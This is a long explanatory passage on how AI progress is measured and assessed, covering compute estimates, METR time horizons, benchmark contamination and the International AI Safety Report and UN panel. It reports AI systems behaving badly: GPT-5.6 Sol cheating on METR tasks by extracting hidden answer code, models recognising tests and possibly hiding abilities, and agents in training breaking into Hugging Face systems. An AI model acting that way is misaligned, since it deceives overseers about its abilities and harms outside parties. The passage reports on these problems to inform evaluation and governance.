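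Epoch AI checked its long-run trend by multiplying the growth in the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of the hardware. The result roughly matched its direct estimate, which supports the arithmetic. But both calculations draw on the same database, so an error in the underlying reports could affect both.

The rates also cannot all continue indefinitely. If training runs grow fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the biggest runs will take up an ever larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of frontier models can continue only if the industry builds computing capacity faster.

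### Scoring companies on what they disclose

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the energy used in training or the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports results for. They contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents.

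Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the scores by almost 10 points on average. IBM finished with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably needed the most to train. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney all scored zero on the nine questions about it.

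The average score rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but the three years' scores do not form a consistent series. In 2023 the team relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and much of the improvement came from information they released for those reports. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new questions, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. It also added companies that scored badly. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria before reporting the fall.

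The change resembles a weather station's move to a new site. To correct for it, the team would have to score the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 questions. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to greater secrecy.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its 2024 entry but gave no figure for its 2025 entry. Companies earn points for disclosing information whether or not anyone has checked it, so a high score doesn't show that the information is accurate.

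### Whether another group could rebuild the figures

Muir Russell's team needed less than two days to rebuild the global land temperature curve from public data. Another group could do something similar with the Transparency Index, because the questions, the company reports and the reasons for each score are public. Wan and colleagues partly tested this by having an AI agent repeat their search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 questions, but overlooked some of what they had found for eight. People still had to remove the irrelevant material it found.

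Training compute is easy to recalculate for models such as Llama 2, whose developers published the details. For closed models, a second group could redo Epoch AI's arithmetic and challenge its assumptions, but it would have to start from much the same leaks and press reports. Nobody appears to have built a separate public series of estimates. Stanford's AI Index uses Epoch AI's estimates in its charts.

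A second group, the research firm SemiAnalysis, has its own model of data centres based partly on satellite images, but sells the results to companies instead of publishing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation also notes that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so a newcomer would have to work out some of that themselves.

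Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis do not always agree. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. They may have been ranking slightly different things. Mears and Wentz could find the mistake in a rival satellite temperature record, but outsiders cannot check these rankings the same way because they can see only one group's calculations.

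## Measuring AI capability when the tests wear out

Figures for computing power describe what goes into a model. Measuring what the model can do requires tests, and researchers have to keep writing new ones as models saturate the old ones. Two organisations have still tried to maintain a continuous series. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, converts test results into hours of human work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index.

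### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human would take to do the work. An agent is a model that works through a task step by step, using tools that let it do things such as run programs.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One task, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

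The team timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings. Each agent tried each task about eight times.

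To turn these results into a time horizon, the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The curve is easiest to understand in terms of odds:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^slope

A computer searches for the time horizon and slope that best match the agent's successes and failures. When a task's length equals the time horizon, the agent's odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 30-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task.

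A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of this length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

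Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. The researchers trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's estimate together.

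Small differences in the doubling time soon add up. For a model that starts at two hours, a year of growth gives:

doubling every 7 months: 2 × 2^(12/7) = about 6.6 hours

doubling every 4 months: 2 × 2^(12/4) = 16 hours

After two years the results would be about 22 hours and 128 hours, or nearly three working days and more than three working weeks.

### When models outgrew the tasks

By late 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

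METR retested 14 of the 33 models for which it had earlier estimates. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the curve steeper.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
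| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first four rows date from January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The last row, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), includes that correction. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the task set was nearly saturated. At the time, none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the range for Opus 4.6 was well above the length of any task METR had tested.

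In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The next month it ran into a different problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

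The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026) that it could be 11.3 hours or 270 hours, and that the margin of error ran from 5 to 11,400 hours. Earlier results had the same problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

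Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's November update and warned that measurement was becoming more difficult. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

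Open-ended tasks are harder to saturate, but people have to judge the answers, which is slow and partly a matter of opinion. If a computer can score a task, developers can use the same kind of scoring to train models by trial and error, so models may improve faster on these tasks than on work that nobody can score automatically.

### Disputes over the time horizon

METR's chart has become one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often post it as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR rejects that reading because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length, with those for visual computer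 use 40 to 100 times shorter.

It also matters whose work is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested the method on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire. A horizon based on experienced staff's times would be much shorter.

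The researchers also rated tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. That is a reasonable answer to critics who doubt the trend, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These forecasts converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, so the gap may partly reflect a bad conversion rather than a fault in METR's measurements. The gap is still a strong reason not to treat a horizon from test tasks as a forecast for real research.

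Other disputes are about the statistics. In a March post on its own method, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest task estimates are probably too high, and correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR also errs in the other direction by ignoring failed human attempts, and that counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

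The logistic curve assumes that making a task ten times longer makes it harder by the same amount, whatever its original length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady improvement. METR tried several other curves and found that reasonable ones lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, usually within its published margin of error.

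Forecasts also depend on the choice of growth curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several curves fit the data and give very different dates for the same milestone. METR replies that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Its reply is convincing about the past but doesn't establish which curve a government should use for 2030.

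An independent check supports the general trend. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from how well models did on them, then converted that difficulty into the time a human would need. It found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months.

### Leaked answers and recognised tests

Saturation affects ordinary benchmarks even sooner. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. At a score of 95%, chance alone can shift the result by about two percentage points either way, so the test cannot separate a model that scores 95% from one that scores 96%. Faulty questions make this worse, because a model can lose points for a correct answer.

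Contamination means that test questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data. Much of that data comes from the internet, where people discuss popular benchmarks and post solutions. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created roughly a thousand new problems to match a popular test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8% worse on the new problems, although the scores of the most capable models hardly dropped.

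METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. When it left out the public ones, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is good at that type of problem and that a few tasks can have a large effect on the result, which is plausible. But only Anthropic can search its training data, so METR could not confirm Anthropic's statement itself.

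Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. With one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell the difference could behave better during a safety test than in normal use, or hide an ability that would lead to restrictions, so researchers can't assume that a low score means low ability. Carbon dioxide measurements don't have this problem, because sampling the air doesn't change how much carbon dioxide is in it.

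### Joining old tests to new ones

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a way to compare models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve:

log odds of a correct answer = slope × (capability − difficulty)

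A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In this invented example, both slopes are 1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

With a slope of 1, a score of 88% puts a model 2 points above a benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 12% puts it 2 points below. Model B is therefore 2 points above the old benchmark and 2 points below the new one, so the new benchmark is 4 points harder. Model C must be 4 points more capable than model A, even though they took no test in common. Epoch AI's software does this kind of calculation for all models and benchmarks at once.

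The method determines only the differences between models, so Epoch AI has to choose the numbers on the scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers present AI capabilities, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Celsius scale also originally rested on two fixed points, the freezing and boiling of water. But a degree has a physical meaning, whereas nobody can say what ability a model gains between 130 and 135 without going back to the individual tests.

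Climate researchers join the records of two instruments in a similar way. A weather service that replaces a thermometer can run the old and new ones side by side for a year. If the old one reads 0.3°C higher on average, researchers subtract 0.3°C from its earlier readings. This is homogenisation with a direct overlap, and it works only if the old thermometer's error was the same in earlier years.

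In the index, the overlap consists of models that have taken both tests, like model B. The join assumes that one general ability explains most of the scores. Two thermometers at the same site measure the same air, but a coding test and a mathematics test may measure different skills. A developer can also train a model for one of the tests, and a change in what developers train for would then appear in the index as a change in general capability.

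Contamination further weakens the join between the benchmarks. Suppose model B had memorised some answers and would otherwise have scored only 73% on the old benchmark, which would place it 1 point above that benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark would then be only 3 points harder than the old one, and the true gap between models A and C would be 3 points rather than 4. Leaked answers to the old test would have exaggerated later progress by a third, even if nobody had cheated on the new one.

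The researchers found that estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though their method used no information about dates. This is some evidence that the scale captures something real. Both the index and METR's time horizons also show faster progress from 2024, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely heavily on tests with clear right answers, where training has improved models most.

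METR's change of tasks in January had a more direct overlap, since METR ran the same 14 models on the new set. Climate scientists cannot measure the air of 1900 with a modern thermometer, but AI researchers can retest an old model as long as someone keeps it available. METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its trend from 2019 still joins the old estimates for those models to the newer ones.

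### Who pays for the tests and who runs them

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

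OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

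Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open about its arrangement with OpenAI. It published the terms, under which OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It also promised to tell future contributors upfront who was paying and who would have access. Epoch AI kept the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. A model doing much better on the problems whose solutions its developer has seen is a warning sign. When Epoch AI added a harder set of 50 problems later that year, again with OpenAI's money, it held back 20 of them.

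In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. The earlier 25% may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. But a customer or an official who relied on the announcement would have expected a much better model than the one on sale.

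Developers can choose the settings that suit their model best, and they do not have to publish a disappointing result. Outsiders have less reason to favor a model, but may fail to bring out its best performance. METR got different results even from the same tasks when it changed the software it uses to run them. The horizon for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. When METR compared the scores task by task, o3 had done significantly worse with the new software. A score therefore needs a record of the setup, just as a carbon dioxide reading needs a record of its calibration.

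Outside testers also depend on the companies they test. METR has received access to models, and tokens to run them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, which still reported the record rate of cheating. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

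## The International AI Safety Report and where its numbers come from

Few officials have time to judge disputes over time horizons or training compute for themselves. Since 2024 they have been able to consult an assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. The report contains no original measurements and relies on figures from Epoch AI, METR, universities and the AI companies.

### From Bletchley to a second edition

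The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the science of advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. The report was first called the State of the Science Report, but the UK government renamed it when it announced a panel of 32 advisers.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* scheduled the fuller version for the last quarter of that year, but it came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The UK government's announcement, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, named the IPCC as the inspiration and listed the United States and China among more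 than 30 countries that backed the mandate. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report published the First and Second Key Updates in October and November 2025. The second full edition, by Bengio and colleagues, came out on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The panel gives technical feedback, but the writers have full control of the text and Bengio has the final say. The writers make no policy recommendations.

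Companies, civil society groups and other experts also comment on drafts, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The published Safety Report includes neither the comments nor the replies. The IPCC makes both public for its own reports.

Under this arrangement, the writers can produce a new edition in about a year, and governments cannot weaken the text. But this also means that governments have not approved it. According to a disclaimer at the front of the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a government can easily disown a finding it dislikes.

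### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition to help governments with the evidence dilemma. AI systems change within months, but researchers need much longer to collect and assess evidence of their effects. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or even harmful rule, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to preventable harm.

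Rules based on training compute show the risk of acting early. Some governments use a training compute threshold to decide which models need extra precautions, but a model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it if it computes for longer when it answers. Companies faced the opposite risk, of acting too late, in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Several released the models with additional safeguards instead of waiting for proof of the danger.

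The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have called for such measures, including safety tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and have begun to introduce them. Even if a duty to report incidents turns out to be badly designed, a government will learn something from the reports.

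The UN's scientific panel on AI described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel, so its agreement is not independent support.

The dilemma also influenced the choice of topics. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Bengio writes in a foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower scope complements the UN panel's work. But the evidence for some emerging risks consists largely of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Companies' unpublished tests also matter more for these risks than for copyright, so the narrower scope probably made the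 report more dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

### Who supplied the figures

Two sections of the 2026 edition cover what AI can do now and what it may be able to do by 2030. They contain five data charts, and their main text gives 18 numerical findings about AI. This count includes each finding once per section and excludes the scenarios for 2030 and the technical supplement. The table shows who produced the charts and findings.

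| Source | Charts | Numerical findings |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3 | 4 |
| METR | 1 | 5 |
| AI companies | 0 | 5 |
| Other academic papers | 1 | 2 |
| Forecasting and policy institutes | 0 | 2 |
| Stanford's AI Index | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI and METR together supplied four of the five charts and half of the findings. Epoch AI's charts show benchmark scores, training compute and company revenue. Its researchers also produced the estimates for the growth of training compute and datasets, the efficiency of training and the cost of a training run.

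METR's time horizons appear in both sections. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI. METR also asked forecasters whether AI could soon make six years' progress in two years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, while generalists with a strong forecasting record gave 8%.

Two of the companies' findings are their own test results, OpenAI's on undergraduate exams and Google's on graduate-level science questions. A third is that both companies' models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A fourth is that Meta plans to spend $65 billion and OpenAI $500 billion. The last is an estimate that programmers finish some tasks 20–30% faster with AI assistants, and two of the three studies cited for it came from industry.

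Academic papers supplied fewer of the report's numbers. In one, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. None of the data producers in the table had given much attention to that kind of gap.

The technical supplement has about a dozen more findings, seven of them from Epoch AI. Elsewhere in the 2026 edition, a chart from the AI Index shows how many notable models each country produced in 2024, but it relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

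### Following two numbers back

A box at the start of the section on 2030 states that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by then. It gives no source. The main text of the same section puts the possible growth at roughly 3,000-fold, based on the present rate of about fivefold a year. The writers do not explain the difference, but the number of years may account for it:

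three years: 5³ = 125

five years: 5⁵ = 3,125

An official who read only the box would come away with a figure about 25 times smaller than one who read on.

The main text cites two Epoch AI pages for the growth rate. The title of one, from 2024, gives it as "4-5x per year". Fourfold annual growth over five years gives a factor of 1,024, a third of the figure in the text. A reader can look up how Epoch AI's staff estimated each model's compute in its database. For recent frontier models, the reader usually can't trace the estimates any further, because the developers have not published the figures.

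Some of the report's other arithmetic is hard to follow. Bengio and colleagues write that if training methods improve at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a model's abilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper end is sixfold a year, which would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300 over four years. A range of 10 to 100 fits improvements of two- to threefold a year much better.

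The second number, among the most prominent in the 2026 edition, is the length of the programming tasks that AI agents can now "reliably" complete: about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The section on 2030 shows that "reliably" here means 80% of the time, so an agent still fails at one such task in five. The two lengths are consistent with METR's estimate that they double every seven months:

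30 minutes ÷ 2^(12/7) = about 9 minutes

This number comes from the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Readers can check it more thoroughly than the number for training compute, because METR has published its method and outside statisticians have reanalysed its results. But nobody outside METR can rerun its private tasks or judge whether they resemble real work.

The International AI Safety Report also doesn't make clear which version of METR's results it used. It gives the horizon for 50% success as just over two hours in one section and 2.5 hours in another, citing the same paper both times. The best model in that paper, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Both figures are longer than that and probably come from METR's later updates.

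### Expertise and dependence

Some of the people who produce the data also helped to write the Safety Report. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who is in the writing group, is the first author of the study behind the estimates of training efficiency. Nestor Maslej, a core writer, is the first author of the 2025 AI Index. Charlotte Stix, also in the writing group, works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

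IPCC authors also assess their own papers, and it would be foolish to exclude the people who know a figure best, because their knowledge can make the text more careful. For example, Bengio and colleagues give a central estimate of threefold a year for training efficiency, but add that the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Someone who had read only the study's headline might have left out that range.

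The Safety Report's dependence on Epoch AI's data is harder to defend. IPCC authors can compare HadCRUT with three other temperature records, but there is no comparable public series to check Epoch AI's training compute data against, so a systematic error in that data would probably pass into the Safety Report unnoticed. Adding authors from other institutions would not solve this problem unless some of them had their own data.

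Eighteen industry organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition. They can correct mistakes about their own systems that nobody else could spot. They also have reasons to object to unflattering findings, and readers cannot tell whether they did, because their comments are not public. The edition does include at least some unwelcome evidence, since METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, appears in the same section as the studies that found it made them faster.

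Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any source that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half of its authors working at one. Of the 170 sources that first appear in the two sections on capabilities, 47 (28%) have an asterisk. Another 18 are Epoch AI's own publications, which have none. The asterisk is a useful warning that other assessments could copy, but it does not cover funding or access.

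The technical supplement explains that the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark are unpublished, so models can't encounter them before a test. It gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, but does not mention that OpenAI has access to most of the problems and solutions. The source has no asterisk because Epoch AI is a nonprofit.

### What developers keep to themselves

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges gaps in the evidence available to it. Its section on technical and institutional challenges describes information that developers have and outsiders lack, including what data was used for training, what safety problems arose and how models performed on internal tests. This secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

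Training data matters for safety as well as copyright. Researchers have shown that removing certain material from the data can stop a model from learning dangerous information about biological threats. If a company does not disclose what it removed, outsiders have to test the finished model for that knowledge, and their tests may miss some of it.

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers cannot repeat the process to check a developer's technical claims. Companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they release, so public tests may lag behind the most capable models.

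Some problems appear only when people start using a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. Records of real conversations could reveal such problems, but AI companies hold most of those records.

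### How the writers express confidence

Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10²⁶ FLOP but, unlike the IPCC, they do not define "likely" numerically. Their sections on capabilities and on institutional challenges use no common scale for confidence, and often describe how much experts agree instead. One table lists tasks that "most experts agree" AI can or cannot do, without citing a survey of experts.

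Most of the probabilities in these sections come from outside forecasters. For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. An advantage of this approach is that readers know whose judgement they are getting.

For the wider outlook, the OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI still needs substantial human help. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities. This fairly reflects how much experts disagree, but it gives an official with a limited budget little help in deciding which scenario to prepare for first.

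### What governments have done with it

Governments have used the Safety Report mainly as background for their AI summits. The January 2025 edition informed the Paris summit, and the 2026 edition, with forewords by British and Indian ministers, came out just before one in India. Members of the report's advisory panel are expected to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report*. Australia's industry department, for instance, summarises the findings of Bengio and colleagues on its website and names the country's panel member. These results are modest compared with those of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C.

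The United States backed the first edition but not the second. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, by equitablefutures, reports that Bengio confirmed the decision and said US officials had commented on earlier drafts. The 2026 advisory panel has no US nominee, although many of the writers work at American institutions. The absence matters because American developers produced about 64% of notable models in 2024, by the AI Index's count. But governments do not approve the text, so the US could not delay its publication by withholding support.

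A third edition appears to have no announced date. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home, and the secretariat was still in Britain when the second edition came out. The UK expected talks at the UN, among other discussions, to inform the choice.

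## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Talks at the United Nations produced a second international assessment of AI. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member countries has a vote, adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. It established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five months after the second edition of the Safety Report.

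The UN panel is closer than the Safety Report to what most people meant by "an IPCC for AI", because it is a standing body that every UN member could help create. But governments argued over how much say they should have and gave it a very different design from the IPCC's.

### Forty experts and a yearly report

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size at 40 members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. Each year they must publish a report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without prescribing policy. They can also issue shorter thematic briefs on single issues.

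More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The members elected Bengio, who also leads the Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

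Members are unpaid. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, a critique from the US think tank American Enterprise Institute, warns that this could keep out experts from poorer countries, whose regular jobs may already leave them short of resources. The number of applicants suggests that recruitment was not a problem, but unpaid members still have to find time for the work.

The panel relies on voluntary contributions. Its first report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not list how much each gave.

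The panel may not assess military AI. In June 2025 a draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier UN agreement. By July, negotiators had written into the United Nations' fourth revision that the panel's own activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons. It also treats military chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate, so it can discuss how a terrorist could use a model that helps to design a pathogen, but not how an army could.

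### How the design differs from the IPCC's

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 40 experts |
| Who chooses the experts | Elected scientific leaders, from nominees of governments and observers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who sets the procedures | Governments | The panel |
| Outside review | Two rounds by experts, with published comments and replies | Informal consultation |
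| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The panel |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | One year |
| Confidence ratings | Two defined scales | None |

The difference in procedures may matter most. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, explains for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves. Anyone who thinks IPCC authors have ignored an objection can look up the procedure and check whether the authors followed it. Critics of the UN panel have far fewer agreed rules to check its conduct against.

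In return, the panel works much faster. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report in under four months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The IPCC took about as long to agree on the outline of its 2021 report. Ressa told reporters at a United Nations briefing that members had written the text in about a month and a half, with figures that ran through May.

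Thematic briefs can come out even faster, though Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about this, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post updates on the same page. Anyone who quotes a brief needs to record which version they used, as with NOAA's temperature series.

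### What governments wanted from the panel

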